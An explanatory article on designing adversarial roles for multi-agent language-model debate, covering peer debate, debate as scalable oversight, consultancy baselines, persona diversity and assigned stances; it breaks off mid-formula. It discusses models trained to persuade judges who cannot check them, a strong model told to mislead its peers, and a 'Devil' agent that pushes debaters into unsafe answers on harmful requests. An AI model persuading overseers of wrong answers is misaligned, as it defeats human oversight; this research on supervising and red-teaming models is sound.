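# Designing roles for adversarial language-model agents: opposition, incentives, balance and fit to the task

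## What adversarial roles are and what they are for

Adversarial roles are the parts that language models play when a designer sets them against one another. One model may propose an answer while another attacks it, or two models may defend rival answers before a third that picks the winner. Researchers at OpenAI proposed a contest of this kind in 2018 to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Starting in 2023, other groups used similar exchanges to get more accurate answers from existing models. Both lines of work are called debate, so it is easy to assume that a result from one applies to the other, when it may not.

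### The vocabulary

Suppose a programmer submits a change to a payment system's code. One model argues that the change is safe, another argues that it will charge some customers twice, and a judge reads both arguments and decides whether to accept the change.

Each of these is an agent, meaning a language model run with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. An agent's role is its function in the exchange, here defender, attacker or judge. A persona is a description of character, background or style, such as "a security engineer with twenty years' experience". The attacker has the same role with or without that persona. A stance is the position an agent defends, here that the change is safe or that it is not. The base model is the trained model that the agent runs on. All three agents may share one base model and differ only in their instructions and in what they have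 read.

Usage varies. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey of the field, count stance as one ingredient of a persona, along with background and personality. It helps to separate stance from persona, because changing the security engineer into a cheerful intern preserves the disagreement about the code, while giving both agents the same stance removes it. A role also need not include a stance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a proposer, which writes a solution to a programming problem and argues for it, and a critic, which reads the solution and chooses whether to agree.

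### Two purposes of debate

In peer debate, the agents work towards a better joint answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual form. Several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy is then shown the others' answers and asked to take them into account in an updated response, and the cycle repeats. No prompt tells any copy to disagree. One example asks for the number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy reaches 225 by guessing, while the other calculates 595. After reading the other's working, the mistaken copy changes its answer to 560, and a round later to the correct 595. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 85%, against 77% for a single agent.

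In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how a person can reward a system for good answers without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In their game, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and each agent is trained to win. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh the point once somebody raises it. Irving and colleagues hope that honesty wins when both agents play as well as they can. In a small trial with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a classifier that saw only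 six pixels of each image. Its accuracy was 59.4% without a debate and 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

These purposes call for different instructions, most clearly on how to treat an agent that changes its mind. In peer debate, changing one's mind is often the goal, as with the gems. But if Alice drops Alaska halfway through the holiday game and proposes Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat her opening answer. Irving and colleagues grant that this rule would be unnatural between people who are learning from each other, but they are interested in agents that have already learned in training to use the best arguments available.

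A peer debater has to start with its own answer and give it up for a good reason but not for a bad one. Du and colleagues found that their copies of the model were rather agreeable, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to better final answers. A debater before a judge has to defend its side, find the flaw in the other case and present it in a form the judge can check. The measure of success is the accuracy of the group's final answer in peer debate and the accuracy of the verdict in judged debate.

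Systems with a judge can serve different purposes. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave one agent an affirmative role and another a negative role, told the negative side to disagree, and had a judge decide the final answer. The purpose was still peer debate, because the system aimed to stop a model from keeping its first mistaken answer, and the judge usually ran on the same base model as the debaters. On 200 arithmetic questions whose obvious answer is wrong, the system scored 37.0%, against 26.0% for the base model alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They are concerned with supervision, so they measure how accurate a judge is when it is weaker than the debaters.

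### Self-consistency and consultancy

A debate uses more computation than a single answer and gives a judge more text. Either could raise accuracy even if the opposition between the agents had no effect. Researchers therefore need a comparison that keeps the extra computation and text but removes the opposition.

The standard comparison for peer debate is self-consistency, introduced by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. One model answers the same question many times, each time without access to its other attempts, and the method returns the most common final answer. With forty samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school maths problems.

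How many samples would make a fair contest? Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula based on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest messages, the debate costs as much as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate samples. Here r is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reading them in the prompt. Three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5 come to nine samples. Du and colleagues did include a majority vote, which scored 81% on the school problems against the debate's 85%, but it was a vote among three agents, so the debate had much the larger budget.

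The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single pass by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with repeated sampling instead. An earlier study by Choi and colleagues averaged accuracy over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A plain vote over those five agents' opening answers, before any of them had read another's, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lowered accuracy.

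Later work mostly agrees. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) set a fixed token limit for reading and reasoning combined, and self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 matched settings. The gap nearly closed when the limit was high, so part of debate's disadvantage came from the tokens used for reading. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of small models, debate outperformed a single agent but had no advantage over a vote among nine samples.

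Self-consistency only works when a program can match and count the answers. Two reviews of the same code change will hardly ever be identical, so voting can't choose between them. For open-ended output, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the debate with one extra model call that reads all the separate samples and selects or merges them.

Measuring what an opponent adds to a judged debate requires a comparison that keeps the judge and removes the opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. In a debate, two people who had the story defended the two candidate answers and could show the judge short quotations. In a consultancy, there was only one such person, whose assigned answer was wrong half the time. The consultant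 had twice as much space as a debater, so the judge could receive as much argument per round as in a debate. Human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

Michael and colleagues made the consultant argue for the wrong answer so often because they wanted to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is. Consultancy also resembles an everyday situation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

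Forcing the consultant to argue for some wrong answers makes consultancy easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, debate beat it on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When they ran open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, the judge was as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main comparison because nobody has to argue for a solution they would not endorse. In that fairer comparison, adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge and had no effect in the other two.

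One confound remains, since the judge sees a case for each side in a debate but only one side's case in a consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) addresses this with double consultancy, where the judge reads a consultant for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy is therefore due to refutation.

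### Four places where opposition can lie

"Adversarial" can describe several features of a design, and a system may have one of them without the rest. In the case of the payment code, the two agents could be opposed in:

- Tone. The attacker's prompt asks for blunt, hostile comments and the defender's for courteous ones, though neither prompt favours a conclusion.
- Position. The defender must argue that the change should go in, and the attacker that it should stay out.
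- Reward. In training, the attacker gains a point whenever the judge rejects the change, and the defender loses one.
- Evidence. The defender has the test results, the attacker has last month's error logs, and neither can open the other's file.

Tone is the weakest of these, since two agents can be rude to each other and still agree about the code. Most designers use position, which they can set by instruction alone. Liang and colleagues tested four versions of such an instruction, ranging from one that demanded consensus on every point to one that forbade it. The version that forbade it produced a disagreement rate of 0.988 on a scale from zero to one, but a milder prompt produced better translations. The milder prompt told the agents that they need not fully agree, because the aim was to find the correct answer.

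Two agents can argue opposed positions without having opposed rewards, since an agent that only follows a prompt gains nothing by winning. Agents can also have opposed rewards without disagreeing. In the game of Irving and colleagues, one side's win is the other's loss, but the rules allow both agents to open with the same answer.

Evidence gets less attention than it deserves. In most debates every agent sees the same material, so, as *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) observes, the exchange mainly reweights or revises answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a formal version of this. Let Y be the correct answer, X the material all agents share, and X₁ to X_K what each agent holds privately. If the private material carries no information about Y beyond what X already gives, written I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X) = 0, then the transcript H carries none either, so I(Y; H | X) = 0. This is because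 the agents composed the transcript from that material plus chance, and neither can add information about Y. Debate can still be useful, because a real model rarely extracts everything from what it has read, and debating is one way to apply more computation to the same material. Self-consistency is another, which is why comparing the two is so important.

When the evidence is divided among agents, communication can help in a way that voting cannot. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) notes that no amount of resampling will give an agent a clue it never had. Agents may still fail to pool what they know. On HiddenBench, a test that splits the relevant facts among the members of a group, groups drawn from 15 models reached 30.1% accuracy, while a single agent holding all the facts reached 80.7%, according to *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. In the science-fiction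 experiment, by contrast, both debaters had the whole story and the judge did not.

### How designers build these systems in practice

Motger and colleagues reviewed 141 studies found in searches ending in July 2025. They counted 151 designs because some studies tried more than one arrangement.

| Feature | Share of designs |
|---|---|
| Agents have differing personas | 53.6% |
| Agents share one persona | 44.4% |
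| Personas left unspecified | 53.6% |
| Personas chosen by hand | 28.5% |
| Personas generated automatically | 17.9% |
| All agents in a debate run on one base model | 81.5% |
| Agents in a debate run on different base models | 27.8% |
| A judge takes part | 38.4% |

The rows overlap for two reasons. A design that compares several set-ups counts under each of them, so the two base-model figures add up to more than 100%. Whether personas differ is also a separate question from how the designer assigned them, so every design can appear once under each question. Even so, it is odd that 53.6% of designs have differing personas and 53.6% have unspecified ones. Each figure is 81 of 151 designs, so at least 11 designs must have both. Presumably some of these give their agents opposing sides and no further description, since the survey treats a stance as part of a persona.

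The figures describe peer debate better than judged debate. Motger and colleagues left out one-way criticism without a discussion and debates with human participants, such as the science-fiction experiment. In the debates they included, one base model typically plays every part, and the differences between agents come from the prompt.

Researchers have seldom checked which of those differences matter. According to Motger and colleagues, studies that want diverse agents usually write the roles, stances and areas of expertise by hand, and rarely test diversity as a separate variable. If a design changes the personas, stances and judge together, researchers cannot tell what the personas contributed. More than half of the designs use differing personas, but their popularity is little evidence that they improve the answers.

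## Why different personas rarely produce different answers

Designers give agents different personas in the hope that several points of view will catch more mistakes than one. But a language model playing a lawyer and a programmer may not approach a problem in different ways, as people in those jobs often do, because the same base model writes both answers. Even if the personas do lead to different answers, the debate still has to favour the right one.

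Ferreira, Liu and Zheng tested the idea in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* with 23 open-weight models and more than 5,500 runs on five tasks: arithmetic, school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice academic questions (MMLU), everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) and short biographies of computer scientists. They varied the agents by persona, sampling temperature and base model, but never told them to defend opposite sides. They compared each debate with a vote among the same number of generated answers, so a debate with three agents and three rounds was matched with a vote among nine separate answers.

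### Measuring how much personas differ

The personas in the main test were deliberately odd, and included a Soviet-era bureaucrat, a dread pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks only in koans. Ferreira and colleagues measured how similar two personas were by feeding each description to the model that would play it and recording the model's internal representation, a long list of numbers. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

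The similarities go into a matrix S with a row and a column for each persona, and the diversity of the team is the determinant of that matrix, D = det(S). For three personas with pairwise similarities a, b and c, this comes to

D = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, D is 1 + 1.458 − 2.43 = 0.028. If every pair has a similarity of 0.3, D is 1 + 0.054 − 0.27 = 0.784. Geometrically, D is the squared volume of the box that the three lists span when drawn as arrows of length one. Arrows that nearly coincide span an almost flat box. Two identical personas make D zero, however unusual the third one is, which an average of the similarities would miss.

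Fifty personas make 19,600 possible trios. For each model, the researchers ranked all of them by D and chose eleven, ranging from the most redundant to the most diverse. A second measure, based on the two closest personas in each trio, gave nearly the same ranking. Results from a separate model built for comparing sentences matched only loosely, with a median correlation of 0.29, so D describes how one particular model represents the personas and may not match a human reader's sense of how different they are.

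### What the personas changed

| Task | Debate without personas | Change with near-identical personas | Change with the most diverse personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2% | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| MMLU | 76.5% | −4.2 points | −1.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.3% | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that were correct) | 55.6% | −7.1 points | −3.8 points |

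Personas lowered accuracy on all four of these tasks, and trios of near-identical personas lowered it most. More diverse personas recovered only part of the loss. On arithmetic, where most models already scored close to 100%, personas made little difference on average, but some models' scores changed sharply. With the most diverse personas, Phi-4's score rose from 66% to 93%, while Ministral-3-8B's fell from 96% to 54%.

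Ferreira and colleagues suspect that playing a persona uses capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. Two findings fit this explanation, though neither shows what happens inside the model. The loss was smaller for stronger models, and the length of a persona's description explained less than 9% of the variation in how much harm it did, so the added length was not the main problem.

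The result about disagreement matters more for role design than the loss of accuracy. In the first round, the agents have not read each other's answers, so any differences between them must come from their personas or from chance. Across 92 combinations of model and task, the correlation between the diversity of a trio's personas and its first-round disagreement averaged −0.01, meaning that trios with very different personas disagreed about as often as trios with nearly identical ones.

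Persona distance is therefore a poor proxy for disagreement. The determinant measures how differently a model represents the persona descriptions, but a model can represent a bureaucrat and a pirate very differently and still calculate the same number of gems in both roles. A designer who wants agents to disagree should count how often their first answers differ.

The same result casts doubt on one of the researchers' explanations. They propose that similar personas push all the agents into the same error, which a vote cannot remove, while varied personas scatter the errors. But scattered errors would normally cause more disagreement in the first round, and varied personas did not increase it.

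In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave agents ordinary professions as personas. On school maths problems, a team of a general assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7% when the researchers took a vote over its first answers. Five copies of the same model without personas scored 94.0%. On medical exam questions, a team that included a doctor scored 82.4%, against 79.4% without personas, so a persona that fits the subject may be more useful.

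The order of speaking can also remove whatever variety the personas provide. In some designs, one agent answers and the next reads that answer before writing its own. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that agents in such debates often just polished the first agent's answer and offered no idea from their own expertise. One remedy is to have every agent write a draft before it reads the others' answers.

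The easiest way to vary agents is to change the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Ferreira and colleagues compared votes in which every sample had the same temperature with votes in which the temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. The average difference was at most 0.41 points, which could be due to chance.

### Why exchanging answers may not help

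Choi and colleagues argue that even when agents start with different answers, exchanging those answers does not necessarily make the agents more accurate on average.

Their model works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The chance that an agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the balls. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has just read, counting its own. If an agent has n balls and reads m answers, of which c are correct, its chance of being right becomes

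p_new = (np + c) / (n + m)

where p was its chance before. If the agents are all alike, they are each right with probability p, so the expected value of c is mp. Putting that into the formula gives (np + mp) / (n + m), which is p again. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale.

If five agents each have six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones, each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers are right. Each agent then adds one ball per answer, which gives it 9 right balls out of 15, still 60%. If all five answers happen to be right, every agent rises to 73%, and if only one is right, every agent falls to 47%. The debate therefore changes accuracy in individual cases but not on average.

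A vote is more accurate than the individual agents. With two possible answers, a majority of these five is right 68.3% of the time. If they debate for one round before voting, the figure drops to 67.5%. Each agent is as accurate as before, but all five have now been influenced by the same answers, which may be better or worse than average by chance, so their errors are no longer independent. Choi and colleagues also found that, on average, a vote over the opening answers scored higher than the debate that followed.

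The paper also tracks the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and describes it as essentially flat, which is true for several tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the medical questions was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds, but accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The theorem seems to be a decent approximation for some tasks and a poor one for others.

The proof's assumptions suggest why. It requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when each agent reads only some of the others or when the agents differ in ability. The urn model also gives every answer the same weight, so its agents never distinguish a sound argument from one that contains a mistake, although doing so is the reason for having a debate.

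If right answers carry more weight than wrong ones, accuracy should rise. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by locking in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. No real system could follow this rule, because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. They also tried practical substitutes that favour the majority's answer. These raised the average over all tasks from 73.3% to about 76%, still just below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

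Other researchers have looked for realistic sources of the same bias. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that accuracy should rise if agents weight each answer by its author's confidence and more confident agents are more often right. More varied opening answers improve the starting point but don't change the martingale. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training can have a similar effect to confidence weighting if it steers an agent's private criticism of what it reads towards the truth. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), the same debate protocol gained almost nothing over a vote with Qwen2.5-3B but had a lasting advantage with the newer Qwen3-4B.

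*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets the martingale result of Choi and colleagues beside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who proved that a response strongly consistent with the truth raises expected accuracy in the next round. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hu and colleagues compare debates with and without such a response, whereas Choi and colleagues average over both. Hu and colleagues do show that debate can beat the initial vote under further conditions.

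Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple way to tell when a round of debate will help. Let u be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right and d the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a fraction p of the agents is right, one round changes accuracy by

(1 − p)u − pd

which is positive only when p is below u / (u + d). Say u is 30% and d is 10%, so the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% gains six points, and a group that starts at 90% loses six, even though its agents are three times as likely to correct an error as to make one. The formula treats u and d as constants, while real agents surely respond to how many of their peers disagree. Still, it explains why the same protocol can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

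### Mixing base models

Different base models were trained differently, so they are more likely to make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three models each, with no two in a team from the same generation of the same company's models. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

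On the four tasks that a program could score, however, the mixed debates were slightly less accurate than a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models (88.4% versus 89.4%). The exact gap was 1.04 points, and on a second set of problems it was 0.93.

The two findings are compatible. The rate of overturned majorities covers only the questions on which the first three answers went wrong, so it leaves out the right answers that agents gave up. Across all debates, agents switched from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. The vote also starts with nine answers and the debate with only three, so six more answers would presumably have outvoted some of the mistakes that a debate corrects.

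Mixing models improved the results of voting. In 19 cases, a mixed team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points on a knowledge task. In those cases, the average gain was 13.5 points from debate and 16.4 from voting. A designer using small models can therefore mix them and take a vote without a debate.

There were exceptions. Teams of three strong models scored 0.44 points higher by debating than by voting, and teams of four models, with the weakest included twice, scored 2.80 points higher on MMLU. The 2.80-point gain was the only clear one among 20 comparisons of team type and task, and about one result in 20 will pass the usual statistical test by luck.

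Results are similar when mixed teams are compared with single-model teams. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed teams scored between the worst and the best single-model team. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), they scored below the best single-model team in six of eight cases. One mixture of Qwen and Llama models scored 33.7% on a set of hard arithmetic problems, while Qwen agents debating among themselves scored 58.8%. But on the same problems, a mixture of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0%, although Llama alone scored 39.3% and Ministral alone 20.7%. Neither the martingale argument nor the other mixed-team results give reason to expect a gain that large. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that accuracy can fall during a debate even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones.

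Several earlier studies attribute debate's best results to mixing different models. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, urged researchers in 2025 to use a mix of models. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that these studies did not match token use or cost, so their comparisons don't show how much of the benefit came from extra computation.

A more recent experiment suggests that such gains depend on how accurate the added model is. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) replaced one of three copies of a model in a debate with a different model. They then measured how much more the two remaining copies improved, compared with a debate among three copies. The extra improvement averaged 9.58 points when the replacement was the more accurate model and 0.49 points when it was less accurate. Both kinds of team were equally mixed, so variety alone cannot explain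 the difference.

The gain followed a simple formula:

gain ≈ κ × Γ × ρ

Here Γ is the newcomer's advantage in accuracy, set to zero if it has none, ρ is the chance that an agent with a wrong answer becomes right when the newcomer has the right one, and κ is a fitted constant close to 1. Across nine combinations of models and tasks, the formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the gain, compared with 77.6% for the advantage alone. Nilayam and colleagues concede that the close fit is partly a result of the method, because ρ and the gain both come from the same second-round answers.

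They therefore tested the formula on new cases. Two copies of Qwen-7B were right 58.7% of the time on hard maths problems. A partner 9.1 points better raised accuracy by 7.9 points, and one 21.5 points better raised it by 16.9. The formula had predicted a gain of 15.1 points for the stronger partner, using the value of ρ from the weaker one.

When a weaker model joined the group, the agents disagreed and changed their answers, but accuracy barely improved. On questions that require combining several facts, Gemma agents that had been wrong adopted a Qwen agent's correct answer 62.5% of the time, even though Qwen was 10.8 points less accurate overall. But they also adopted its mistakes. Corrections rose by 9.7 points and new errors by 9.3, and the net gain in accuracy was 1.2 points.

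Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from a stronger model passing its answers to weaker ones. In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could check, the majority was never more accurate than the most influential member at its best. In such cases, asking only the strong model would be cheaper. Depending on the stronger model is also risky. When the researchers told it to defend a plausible wrong answer, the others scored 4.82 points lower on average than when they debated among themselves.

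### Giving agents different methods

A persona specifies who a model should be, but not how it should solve the problem. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning Through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* that this is why personas have so little effect. In psychology, a mental set is the tendency to keep using a familiar approach after it has stopped working. They say that agents with different personas still reason in the same way and get stuck in the same places.

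Their alternative gives each copy of the model its own procedure. In the maths experiments one agent worked step by step, another first stated the general principles involved, and a third wrote a Python program to compute the answer. The agents then read one another's work and revised. Different procedures could produce different answers where a change of character would not, because they are prone to different errors. An agent that writes a program may set the problem up wrongly but is unlikely to multiply incorrectly, while an agent working in prose might make either mistake.

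With GPT-4o-mini on 700 competition maths problems, the mixed-method team scored 71.1%, against 70.6% when all three agents worked step by step. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 41.9% and 40.4%. In a test that combined images and text, GPT-4o reached 79.3%, against 78.3% for the best team that used one method. The program-writing method scored only 53.1% on the maths problems by itself, but including it did not lower the team's score. With LLaMA-3-70B, however, three agents that all wrote programs scored slightly higher on the maths problems than the mixed-method team, 46.4% against 45.7%.

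These margins are small. The gap between 71.1% and 70.6% is four problems out of 700. The comparison with voting is also uneven, because Liu and colleagues took a vote over only three answers, while a debate among three agents over two rounds can take as much computation as nine. Their "persona" condition, which scored 62.4%, tests assigned stances rather than personas in the ordinary sense, because it copies the affirmative and negative roles of Liang and colleagues. Different methods are a more plausible source of different answers than different characters, but Liu and colleagues have not shown that debating adds anything to a vote over the same methods.

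### Questions without a single right answer

Except for the biographies, all the evidence so far comes from questions whose answers can be checked. Personas might help more on contested questions, where many answers are reasonable.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on 195 questions from a New York Times debate series. The five models, each from a different company, were GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique, meaning that no other writer in the same debate made substantially the same point, compared with 3.4% among the models. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility. Two of nine human writers argued this. Others wrote about religious purification or about how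 ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the newspaper invited its contributors and presumably wanted them to disagree. Even so, a figure of 3.4% for models from five companies suggests that a designer can't count on a mixture of base models to supply opposing arguments.

Asking for variety helped somewhat. When Kim and colleagues told models to write sets of essays with arguments as different as possible, between 45% and 82% of each model's main arguments were unique. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct arguments people had made, and it most often missed the narrower and more personal ones.

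Another condition came close to assigning a persona and a stance together. The model received a human writer's main argument, an anonymized biography and a description of tone, and had to write the essay from that person's point of view. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% for models that had seen only the question. Adding the biography and tone closed only part of that gap. Models therefore tend to repeat the same reasons even when they have an opinion to defend and a biography to draw on.

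### Do the results hold for larger models?

Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because these still get enough questions wrong for an improvement to show. Their largest has 109 billion parameters, with 17 billion active at a time. The strongest public models of late 2026 are far more capable, and some of the findings may carry over to them better than others.

The harm from personas is the finding least likely to carry over in full to the strongest current models. It was already smaller for the stronger models in the study, and the largest one, Llama-4-Scout, did better with diverse personas than with a matched vote, by four points on MMLU and two on CommonsenseQA. This result comes from one model and 100 questions per task, but it suggests that a very capable model could adopt a persona without losing accuracy. No experiment here has measured first-round disagreement between personas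 in the strongest current models, so we don't know whether their personas would produce different answers.

Voting has kept its advantage over debate in somewhat larger models. Choi and colleagues ran debates among three GPT-4 agents on four tasks. After three rounds, debate scored 0.6 points higher than a vote on one task and 0.3 to 1.5 points lower on the other three. GPT-4 is now an old model, though, and a stronger one may be better at telling sound arguments from faulty ones, an ability that the martingale model leaves out. The small advantage for teams of three strong models and the contrast between the two Qwen models both weakly suggest this. On easy questions, a stronger model also makes fewer errors for a debate to correct.

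Kim and colleagues observed the repetition of arguments directly in leading models from five companies. If such models make the same case when they aren't assigned positions, a designer who wants a real dispute will probably have to give each agent a position to defend.

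## Assigning positions that cannot both be right

Giving each agent a position creates a dispute only if the positions conflict. Many pairs of roles look opposed but are not. For example, an optimist and a pessimist can both be right about the same plan.

### A test for opposed positions

Two positions are opposed if they meet three conditions:

- The two claims cannot both be true.
- A verdict for one is a verdict against the other.
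- Each side must answer the other's case.

Suppose a company plans to open a shop in a second city. The optimist agent says demand there is strong, and the pessimist agent says the rent is high. Both claims can be true, so a judge can accept both, and neither agent needs to reply to the other. The company gets a list of pros and cons, which may be useful, but the agents haven't argued about whether to open the shop. To create a dispute, the designer could have one agent argue that the shop will make a profit within two years and the other argue that it won't.

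An attacker might argue that a patch introduces a flaw while a defender argues that it does not. Exactly one of them is right, so accepting one position means rejecting the other. If the attacker claims that a customer who clicks twice pays twice, the defender has to show that the code catches the second click, because praising the patch's tidy layout would not answer the claim.

Some published designs assign positions that can both be right. In the essay-marking system of *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), an Advocate describes an essay's strengths on one trait, such as organisation, and a Skeptic describes its weaknesses. The Skeptic reads the Advocate's argument and may challenge it, but neither agent may propose a score. An essay can have a clear opening and a muddled ending, so both agents can be right. Their positions would be incompatible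 if one had to argue that the essay deserves at least four points out of six and the other that it deserves three or fewer.

A design can meet some of the conditions but not others. Two different answers to a sum can't both be right, but both may be wrong, in which case a judge who must choose between them will pick a wrong answer. If a judge instead marks each argument out of ten, two agents who contradict each other can both score nine. Double consultancy fails only the third condition, so the judge has to find the weak points in each argument without help.

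The claims also need to mean the same thing to both sides. If the attacker counts slow code as a flaw and the defender counts only security holes, they may take opposite positions while agreeing about every line of the patch.

### Fixed opposite stances

The simplest method is to assign each agent a side and forbid it to switch. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), each debater had to stay consistent with its stance, point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning and answer the opponent's criticisms, and it could not concede. This produces a full case for each side, even when both agents would have given the same answer without assigned positions.

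Motger and colleagues warn that fixed stances may impose conflict where the task would not naturally require it. For example, even if both agents would answer 56 when asked for 7 × 8, one of them has to argue for another number. A judge who knows less than the debaters may then wrongly conclude that the answer is disputed.

A stricter version pairs the correct answer with the strongest wrong one. Motger and colleagues cite a design by Chen and colleagues in which expert debaters defend these two answers before a non-expert judge. A strong wrong answer makes the test harder because a judge could dismiss a weak one without listening to the debate. Since the researchers know which side is right, they can measure the judge's accuracy.

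But somebody has to know the correct answer in advance, so this version suits experiments and training better than everyday use. When nobody knows the answer, the designer can only pair the two most likely candidates, and both may be wrong. In the treasure-chest problem from the opening section, a debate between the answers 225 and 560 gems would have left out the correct answer, 595. Letting the judge answer "neither" would help.

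### A devil's advocate that always disagrees

A devil's advocate has no position of its own and argues against whatever it reads. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) used one to try to make models' answers safer. A debater responds to a prompt meant to draw out harmful content. A "Devil" agent rejects the response whether or not it is safe, and an "Angel" agent supports it. The debater reads both and responds again, for three rounds in all.

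Asad and colleagues compared this with a peer debate among three models and with a Socratic debate, which adds an agent that takes no side but asks for evidence, examples and clarification. The researchers tested two groups of three small models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and counted the unsafe responses.

| Arrangement | Unsafe responses, first trio | Unsafe responses, second trio |
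|---|---|---|
| One response, no revision | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Each model revises alone | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Peer debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Devil and Angel | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Socratic questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |

The Devil and Angel roles did better than peer debate with the first trio and slightly worse with the second. Debate with a questioner produced the fewest unsafe responses with both trios. The questioner ran on GPT-4o-mini, which may have given it an advantage over a Devil on one of the small models, although Asad and colleagues report that a weaker questioner also helped.

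The Devil and Angel caused the most switches from a safe response to an unsafe one of any arrangement, probably because the Devil attacks good refusals as well as bad answers. This is a bad property in an adviser but useful for finding a model's weak points, and Asad and colleagues use the failures as lessons for later debates.

The Devil and the Angel also do not meet the test. They contradict each other about whether the response is good, but both address the debater. Neither has to answer the other, and no judge decides which is right.

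There is a more basic problem with an agent that always objects, which a small calculation brings out. Let F mean that a patch has a flaw and O that the critic objects. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw after an objection is

P(F | O) = P(O | F)P(F) / [P(O | F)P(F) + P(O | not F)P(not F)]

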